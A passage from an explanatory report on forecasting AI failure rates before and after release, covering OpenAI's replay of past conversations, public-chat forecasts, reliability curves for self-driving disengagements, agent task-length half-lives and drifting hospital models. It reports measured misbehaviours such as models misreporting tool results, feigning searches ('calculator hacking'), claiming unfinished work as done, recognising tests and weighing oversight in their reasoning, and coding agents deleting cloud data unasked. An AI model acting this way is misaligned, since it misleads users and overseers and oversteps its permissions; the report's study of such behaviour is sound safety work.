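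The "later" queries in all these tests came from the same source as the test queries. The method assumes the same will be true in deployment, and the researchers didn't test what happens when it isn't. Attackers adapt their queries to what works. If someone finds a phrasing that succeeds 90% of the time and posts it online, the forecast of 1 in 60 for the riskiest query will be wrong, however well the line fitted. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but note that a trial release doesn't account for changes over time. They also extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires six.

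### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers started from real conversations instead. In the method they call deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers messages that users sent to its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent user messages, and keep each conversation up to that message.
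2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kind to the list of tracked behaviours, fix the grading instructions, and use the rate of each behaviour in the replayed responses as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

A failure here is a response that the grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model, assigns to one of 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Rates below are per 100,000 responses.

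The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to this subset of use.

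### Whether a behaviour becomes more or less common

Before a release, a developer may want to know whether a behaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an adversarial test set of real messages on which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covers 27 changes in rate, one for each of nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases. In 13 of the 27, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13, and the adversarial prompts for 7.

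The simulation's advantage was smaller over all 27 changes, where it was right 20 times and the adversarial prompts were right 16 times. Extremist content accounts for most of the difference. No model produced extremist content on the adversarial prompts, so those prompts predicted no direction, and the researchers counted all three cases as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 large changes and the adversarial prompts for 7. Over all 24 remaining changes, the simulation was right 17 times and the adversarial prompts 16 times.

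The extremism cases show a strength of replay, because a small set of difficult prompts can stop producing failures while thousands of ordinary conversations still contain some. But the results give little reason to think that replay predicts direction much better when the adversarial set still produces failures.

### Forecast rates and observed rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates themselves, a more ambitious task. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. The median error was 1.5-fold, and the largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

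Forecasts can easily correlate highly with observed rates because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that assume GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

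Some of the individual forecasts show why the overall scores are so similar.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
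| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

OpenAI's simulation almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results. It also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that the old rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

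For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so the average depends heavily on a few of them. Without the forecast for made-up facts, the simulation would have scored better on average than the previous rate.

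The researchers point out that the simulation did better where behaviour changed most. Its error was smaller than the previous rate's for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and the previous rate is bound to do badly on those that do because it assumes no change. A developer could instead look at the behaviours for which the simulation predicts a change that large. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous rate on only four of these eight behaviours.

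### An update after the release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks. No one on the team looked at the measured outcomes until the next day, so the second forecasts were also blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

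During the analysis, the researchers found that they had registered the wrong GPT-5.2 rate for made-up facts, 74 instead of 267.7. This error had favoured the simulation. They also corrected an error that had weakened the forecasts from adversarial prompts. Those forecasts used the past relation between test scores and rates in real use. The paper reports the results at all three stages.

| Stage | Better than the previous rate | p | Better than adversarial prompts | p |
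|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the data errors | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation didn't convincingly beat the previous rate at any stage. It did better against the adversarial prompts, but Williams and colleagues say that even the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for the three earlier releases were retrospective.

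### Poor replay or different conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in service, or because users start having different conversations. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If F is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate in this second replay and R the observed rate, then

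$$\frac{F}{R}=\underbrace{\frac{F}{S}}_{\text{different conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S}{R}}_{\text{imperfect replay}}$$

If the replay had been perfect, S would have equalled R, and the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Imperfect replay must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the software that serves users. They have since changed this.

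This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They can also measure the replay error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. But the 2.5-fold limit comes from one model change over a few months. The limit would probably be larger if the new model could do things that users had never thought to ask of the old one.

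If the replay distorts the old and new models' rates by the same factor, a forecaster can correct for this by multiplying the old model's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. The published figures for nine kinds of disallowed content allow a small check of this method. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0, which gives a corrected forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The uncorrected forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4. Over the nine categories, the correction lowers the median error from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold, but it improves four forecasts and worsens four, so this is weak evidence that the correction helps.

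### Changes between one release and the next

Williams and colleagues also found that weekly rates varied a lot within each release. For the median behaviour, this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next, but for the behaviours that varied most, changing the model made more difference.

A single rate for a release therefore hides much of the variation between weeks, and a forecast can be right on average but wrong for many individual weeks. The cause of this variation is uncertain. During a release, OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions and makes other adjustments, while users' requests also change. Chance probably contributes as well. With 200,000 conversations spread over 4 to 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times in an average week, so its weekly rate could easily double or halve by chance.

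The researchers sampled old conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use. They now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts, but they haven't yet shown that this works on a new release.

### Tests that models recognise as tests

Replay also avoids the problem that models can often tell conventional tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test. They also had monitoring models read GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how someone would grade or supervise it. The conventional tests included coding problems, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

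| Measure, as a share of transcripts | Real use | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

To see how this could affect a forecast, suppose a model fails on 1% of responses when it takes a conversation to be real and on 0.1% when it takes it to be a test. A test that it always recognises gives a failure rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in service is

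0.054 × 0.1% + 0.946 × 1% ≈ 0.95%

The test result is too low by a factor of more than 9. A simulated deployment, in which the model suspects a test 5.1% of the time, would give almost exactly the right rate.

This example assumes that a model acts on whatever it can recognise, which may be wrong. A model that can identify an exam question when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while answering one. Monitoring models rated how strongly thoughts about grading or oversight influenced decisions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average ratings were 51 and 73 for the two groups in the alignment tests, 0.25 in the mathematics exam and 0.08 in real use. The problem is therefore likely to be worst in tests of deception and rule-breaking. However, the ratings come from reading the model's reasoning, not from an experiment that changed what the model believed.

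GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests less often in simulated deployment than in real use. A comment on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forum post announcing the method, suggests this may be because tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect it is being tested. A simulation in which they are less common would therefore look slightly more natural than real use.

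### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older models and volunteers who used them for free and agreed to share their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

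*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to show whether a failure rate has doubled.

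The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. Outside researchers would normally have to grade responses without seeing the model's private reasoning. Doing so raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for answers that hid the model's uncertainty.

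Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 flagged a response as misaligned. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test. They had no data on real use from the other companies, so they could not check whether either test predicted failure rates in service. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models.

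### Coding agents and later releases

Replay is harder for coding agents, which read and change files, run programs and use networks. The files may have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the developers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

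They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff used Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were also roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The judge test alone couldn't show this, because a simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate.

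OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for later models but has published little follow-up. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the next model, included forecasts and called the method experimental, with sometimes significant biases. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with later measurements because it had changed the simulation too much. To avoid this, OpenAI could keep a copy of the old software and grading instructions and run them once more on the new model's conversations.

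The replay itself seems to have improved. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 responses and that harmful mental-health responses would fall from about 30 to 20.

For coding agents, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and it reports increases of similar size when staff used the model internally. This is the nearest thing to a checked forecast for agents, though the forecast relied partly on replayed sessions from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, not only on its predecessor's use. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI also reported a simulation on more than 54,000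 internal coding tasks, in which a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation didn't measure how often either model misbehaves in deployment.

### Conditions that the checks didn't cover

The GPT-5.4 check covered only days 7 to 21 after release, so it can't show whether the forecasts would hold after six months, when the users, their requests and the surrounding software would all have changed. Each forecast also concerned a single response. Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates, but they published no test on agents that work for days or accumulate memory.

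Replayed conversations, like reweighted test results, also can't cover kinds of input that haven't occurred yet, such as those from a new tool. If OpenAI let ChatGPT make bank transfers, last month's conversations would give no useful forecast of how often transfers fail. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method can handle such a sudden change in what a model can do.

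OpenAI also doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for their overrepresentation. Estimating elicitation probabilities, as Jones and colleagues do, might also help. Neither approach can find a failure that no past conversation could trigger.

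The search for unfamiliar misbehaviour has had little testing either. According to a retrospective run, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was the only new misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in the whole period. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers take this as evidence that no new kind of misaligned behaviour had a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, assuming the search catches any that appears at least ten times in the sample.

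The same model graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, which can hide its errors. If it misses half of all harassment, both rates are half as high as they should be, and the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict its own grader's results. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but some are weaker than others. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI notes that the grader for made-up facts has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of the cases it flags are mistakes.

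OpenAI also supplied the models, the conversations and the researchers, and there appears to be no independent replication. OpenAI researchers wrote the WildChat study too, and they checked their forecasts against the company's private data. Press coverage has added little scrutiny. For example, the key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* say that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, but not that this figure covers only 13 large changes. An outside auditor could scrutinize the forecasts better without publishing any private conversations. The auditor could hold the forecasts and a fixed copy of the grading software from before the release, then draw a new sample of real responses every month and have people check some of the grades.

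## Failure-time models fitted to vehicle and agent records

The OpenAI forecasts that have been checked covered about two weeks of service. Engineers often have to forecast failures of physical products, such as lasers and car tyres, years ahead. They do this by fitting a curve to the times of earlier failures and extending it forward. Researchers have now fitted such curves to the failures of self-driving cars and AI agents.

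### Three kinds of failure record

The choice of model depends on what engineers can record. If each unit fails only once, like a chip that burns out, they record the time to first failure. If the system keeps running after a failure, they record repeated events. If performance worsens gradually, they can record the degradation. In their review of AI reliability, Hong and colleagues write that first-failure and degradation data on AI systems come mainly from hardware, and repeated events mainly from software.

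For first failures, a common choice is the Weibull distribution. Its hazard rate and the probability S(t) of surviving to time t are

$$h(t)=\frac{k}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{k-1},\qquad S(t)=e^{-(t/\eta)^k}$$

where η sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard rate falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth, it halves for k = 0.5 and quadruples for k = 2. Units that haven't failed also count. A chip that still works after three years shows that its lifetime is more than three years, and the fit uses that information.

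For repeated events, engineers often use a non-homogeneous Poisson process. It has an intensity λ(t), the expected number of failures per unit of time, which can change as time passes. The cumulative intensity is the expected number of failures between times s and t, and it also gives the probability of seeing exactly d of them:

$$\Lambda(s,t)=\int_s^t\lambda(u)\,du,\qquad \Pr(d\ \text{failures})=\frac{\Lambda(s,t)^d}{d!}\,e^{-\Lambda(s,t)}$$

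One common form of λ(t) has the same formula as the Weibull hazard, but it continues to apply after each failure. Suppose a system is expected to fail 10 times in its first 100 days. In the next 100 days, the expected number of failures is about 4 if the shape parameter is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 30 if it is 2. Engineers can't choose between these forecasts from the total for the first 100 days, so they need the date of each failure.

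For gradual degradation, they model a path D(t) and choose a threshold D₀. The system counts as having failed when the path first reaches the threshold:

$$T=\min\{t:\ D(t)\ge D_0\}$$

*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telecommunications lasers that need more current over time to stay equally bright. A laser counts as failed when its current has risen by 10%. For the sepsis alert, D(t) could be the failure rate per patient. If it starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it reaches a threshold of 3% after 10 months and one of 4% after 20. Clark and colleagues point out that the distribution of failure times depends heavily on the threshold.

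This approach lets engineers forecast when the failure rate will cross the limit, but they have to separate the trend from random variation. With 1,000 patients a month, a system with a true failure rate of 2.5% will have an observed rate above 3% in about one month in seven by chance. Fitting a curve to all the months is therefore safer than waiting for the first month above 3%.

Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that they have not yet seen degradation data in AI reliability. This seems too strong, because the replay experiments on sepsis models produced degradation paths, although those paths came from archived data and were not measured on a system in service.

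### Two years of disengagements in California

Self-driving cars have a long public record of repeated events. California requires companies that test them on public roads with a human in the driver's seat to report every disengagement, which is when the car leaves autonomous mode and the human takes over. Since December 2017, the reports have included the date of each disengagement.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled the intensity for vehicle i as

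$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

where x_i(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles. This adjustment prevents a busy month from looking like an unreliable one. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread each month's total evenly over its days. The last two columns of the table give the approximate rates at the start and end of the fitted curves.

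| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Overall rate per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate at start | Fitted rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rate fell for three companies and stayed flat for Zoox. Hong and colleagues conclude that reliability improved overall, but the trends are less certain than they appear in the table.

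Pony AI's hundredfold fall in disengagement rate depends mostly on two vehicles that drove only about 10 miles a day and had all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. For Zoox, the 95% interval around a constant rate runs from 0.46 to 0.77, and 58 disengagements are too few to rule out a moderate trend. If Zoox's rate had fallen by 30% in the second year, with equal mileage in both years, the expected counts would have been about 34 disengagements in the first year and 24 in the second. A constant rate would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

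Even for Waymo, the shape of the curve is uncertain. The published parameters of the best-fitting simple curve imply a rate of 0.076 at the start, 0.094 after eight months and 0.056 at the end. But a curve that can only fall or stay level fits almost equally well (2,769.8 against 2,769.7 on a standard score for which lower is better). A flexible curve with no fixed shape scores 2,756.2, so the real rate probably rose and fell in ways that neither simple curve can follow.

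The researchers also simulated data to check their confidence bands. The bands covered the truth less often than intended when a fleet was small. Coverage came close to the intended level only for fleets of more than about 200 vehicles, and Cruise's was the only fleet that large.

Hong and colleagues fitted their curves to the whole two years and didn't test them as forecasts, so a good fit shows only that a curve can describe past data. Extending the simple curve for Waymo by another year gives a rate of about 0.027, half the rate at the end of 2019. California publishes new reports every year, so anyone can check such a prediction.

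### Why disengagements are a poor measure of failure

A disengagement can happen because the technology failed or because the driver felt unsafe, sometimes in a situation the car would have handled. A car can also fail without a disengagement, for example if it runs a red light and the driver doesn't notice. A company could therefore lower its disengagement rate by telling its drivers to intervene less, without changing the car. Hong and colleagues use disengagements anyway, because it is often hard to determine who was responsible for a collision.

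The records also don't include speed or type of road, so, as with the sepsis score, a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in the system. If a car disengages 0.3 times per thousand miles on city streets and 0.05 times on freeways, cutting the city's share of test miles from 80% to 30% halves the overall rate. The same problem affects comparisons between companies, since Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where driving is probably harder than on most roads.

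Software updates are a bigger obstacle to forecasting degradation. The companies were developing their cars throughout the two years, so the curves measure engineering progress rather than the aging of a fixed system. A falling trend can hide degradation. Suppose each quarterly update cuts the disengagement rate by 20%, and the rate then climbs by 10% before the next update. Over eight quarters the rate falls by 64%, although every version got worse while it was in use. If the company then stopped updating, extrapolating the curve would predict further improvement while the actual rate climbed.

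The models come from conventional software testing, where developers gradually find and remove faults. Hong and colleagues warn in their earlier review that some errors in an AI algorithm may be impossible to remove, so its failure rate may never approach zero. They credit Bastani and Chen (1990) with one remedy, which is to add a constant to the falling failure rate. The forecast rate then levels off at a minimum, but estimating that minimum requires records long enough to show the rate levelling off.

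### Errors that trigger other errors

The Poisson process also assumes that failures don't cause one another. In a self-driving car they can. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the software that places objects on a map receives bad input and may make its own mistake moments later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this with an intensity in two parts:

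$$\lambda(t)=\lambda^0+\sum_{t_j<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-t_j)}$$

Here λ⁰ is a component's own constant error rate, and each t_j is the time of an error in an earlier component. Each earlier error raises the intensity by α, and this effect fades at rate β. An earlier error triggers α/β further errors on average, or 0.6 when α is 0.3 per second and β is 0.5 per second. If there is more than one earlier component, the model has a separate sum for each.

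The researchers tested the model in a driving simulator. They corrupted the inputs from the camera and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, at rates meant to imitate snow, rain and fog. They ran each of seven scenarios 30 times, for 200 seconds per run. They fitted the model on the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

The new model did about as well as ordinary Poisson models when the weather stayed the same, and much better when bad weather came and went. The design of the test may explain part of this advantage. Bad weather lasted from second 50 to 100 and from second 150 to the end, so it covered the whole forecast period but only 80 of the 180 seconds used for fitting. If nearly all errors occurred in bad weather, a constant-rate model would predict only about 44% of the later errors.

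The result suggests that a short-term forecast should account for current conditions, but it doesn't show how to predict when they will change. The model also can't represent degradation, because it holds λ⁰ constant. Pan and colleagues have not yet tried it on data from real operation.

### Missing records and driverless cars

Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a public repository, because researchers have few records to work with. They attribute the shortage to AI developers prioritising accuracy and speed over reliability, companies treating their failure data as proprietary, and universities often lacking comparable testing facilities. The repository includes the disengagement records, simulated driving errors, and experiments on image and biological classifiers.

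It also holds cleaned reports from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm or near harm, mainly from the news. The full database had 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues wrote. Of 126 incidents researchers examined in detail, 72 concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Researchers can use these reports to identify possible causes of failure, but not to calculate a failure rate, because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, nobody knows how many systems are in use and some incidents go unreported. A rise from 100 incidents a year to 200 could mean that systems got worse, that twice as many were in use, or that journalists paid more attention.

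Crash records have a clearer denominator, because companies also report mileage. They matter most for driverless cars, which have no human driver to take over. California's public crash data go back 11 years, but the repository identifies the company and not the vehicle, so researchers can't link a crash to one car's mileage or to the software version it was running.

A fleet's overall crash rate can be lower than human drivers' even when its current rate is higher. Suppose a fleet had 0.8 crashes per million miles over its first 80 million miles and 1.8 over the next 20 million. Its overall rate is 1 crash per million miles. If human drivers on the same roads have 1.5, the fleet's overall rate is a third lower than theirs, but its recent rate is 20% higher. The increase might be due to the company expanding into a city with harder roads rather than to degradation. To tell these causes apart,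 the company would have to report crashes by software version, time since the last update and type of road.

A company would also need many crashes to detect a rise in the crash rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 63 crashes in one period and 94 over the same distance in the next. If the initial rate is 1 crash per million miles, each period must cover 63 million miles. For fatal accidents, at the human rate that RAND used, each period would have to cover about 5.8 billion miles. A company could therefore detect a change with age in minor crashes long before it could detect one in deaths.

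### A half-life for AI agents

AI agents have no comparable public record of service, but researchers have tested them on tasks of many lengths. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% task length is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its success rate would then be

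$$S(t)=2^{-t/t_{50}}$$

where t₅₀ is the 50% task length. This is the Weibull model with k = 1. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another version of the essay, compares it to radioactive decay. An agent that has got through the first ten hours of a task would be no more and no less likely to survive the next hour than an agent that has just begun. One reason to expect this pattern is that a task consists of many steps, each of which could end the attempt.

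Time in this model is the length of a single task, not the agent's age, so a constant hazard during a task doesn't imply that the agent will be equally reliable next year.

Ord found that the model fitted results on a set of research-engineering tasks well. It also makes a prediction that is easy to check. Setting S(t) to 80% gives

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2}\approx0.32$$

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a 50% length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The constant-hazard model implies an 80% length of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but METR's figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, at most 0.19 times the 50% length.

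Ord has since revised his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he says that the hazard rate probably falls during a task, so agents do worse than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks shorter than t₅₀ and better on longer ones. The revision follows a reanalysis by Hamilton, who fitted the Weibull model to METR's data. According to *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agent costs, Hamilton found k between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The two figures for Claude Mythos Preview give k of about 0.69, or lower if its 50% length is above 16 hours. This is consistent with Hamilton's range, but it doesn't show that the Weibull model is right, because a Weibull curve can be fitted exactly to any two such points.

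### Why the hazard rate may only seem to fall

A mixture of tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if the agent doesn't become more dependable as it works, as with the easy and hard runs in the earlier example. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 4.5 hours on half of the tasks and 130 hours on the others. Its average success rate is then 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes and 50% at 16 hours, which matches METR's figures.

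Flawed tasks would have a similar effect. If 10% of tasks at every length were impossible to pass and the agent had a constant hazard on the rest, the ratio of the two lengths would be 0.20. Flawed tasks at that rate could therefore account for nearly the whole gap.

These explanations are hard to separate because METR's test results record whether each attempt succeeded, but not when failed attempts went wrong. Researchers therefore can't estimate the hazard rate directly. They infer it by comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths, and a ten-hour task may differ from a one-hour task in other ways too.

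The fitted curve matters too. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{k}},\qquad \frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=4^{-1/k}$$

A single slope, k (not the Weibull shape parameter), determines the ratio. A few unexpected failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% length. The hazard rate eventually falls for every slope, so some of the apparent decline in hazard on long tasks may come from the choice of curve.

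The table shows success rates from three curves that all have a 50% length of 16 hours. The last two also match the 80% length of 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Human task time | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.69 | Logistic, k = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 24% |

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly agree up to 16 hours and then diverge, so a good fit on short tasks doesn't show how well the agent would do on tasks that take a human more than a week of work.

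METR says that its current tasks also can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. The constant-hazard model would match the 80% length exactly if the true 50% length were 9 hours 38 minutes, but if it were 24 hours, k would be about 0.55 and the gap would be wider.

The shape of the curve also affects forecasts for ordinary work. If 90% of an agent's tasks take a human one hour and 10% take eight hours, the constant-hazard curve predicts that the agent will fail 6.7% of its tasks, and the Weibull curve predicts 12%.

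## Records of deployed medical systems and language-model services

The self-driving companies kept changing their cars, and METR's agents worked only on test tasks, so neither record covers a fixed system in ordinary use. Hospital records come closer, because hospitals sometimes run the same model for years and eventually learn what happened to each patient. Language-model providers produce a different kind of record when they publish accounts of how their services got worse.

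### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted whether a patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C helped outpatient doctors diagnose patients, and System D used measurements from scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The models, input definitions and alert cutoffs stayed the same throughout.

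Kopanitsa compared pre-release validation with the first six months in service and with all later use. One measure was the AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks patients by risk. Another was the calibration slope b, which comes from fitting

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the risk that the model gives and q is the observed risk. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme, and high-risk and low-risk patients differ less than the scores suggest.

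| System | AUC in validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope in validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse at both ranking and calibration. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier than ranking, which fits Systems A, B and C. It fits System D less well, since D eventually lost 19% of its AUC advantage over chance but only 14% of its calibration slope. Guan and colleagues describe an older study with the same pattern as A, B and C, in which seven models of acute kidney injury kept ranking patients about equally well for nine years while their predicted probabilities drifted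 away from the observed rates.

### How a good ranking can hide wrong probabilities

Suppose a fault in the data feed doubles every score that the sepsis model produces.

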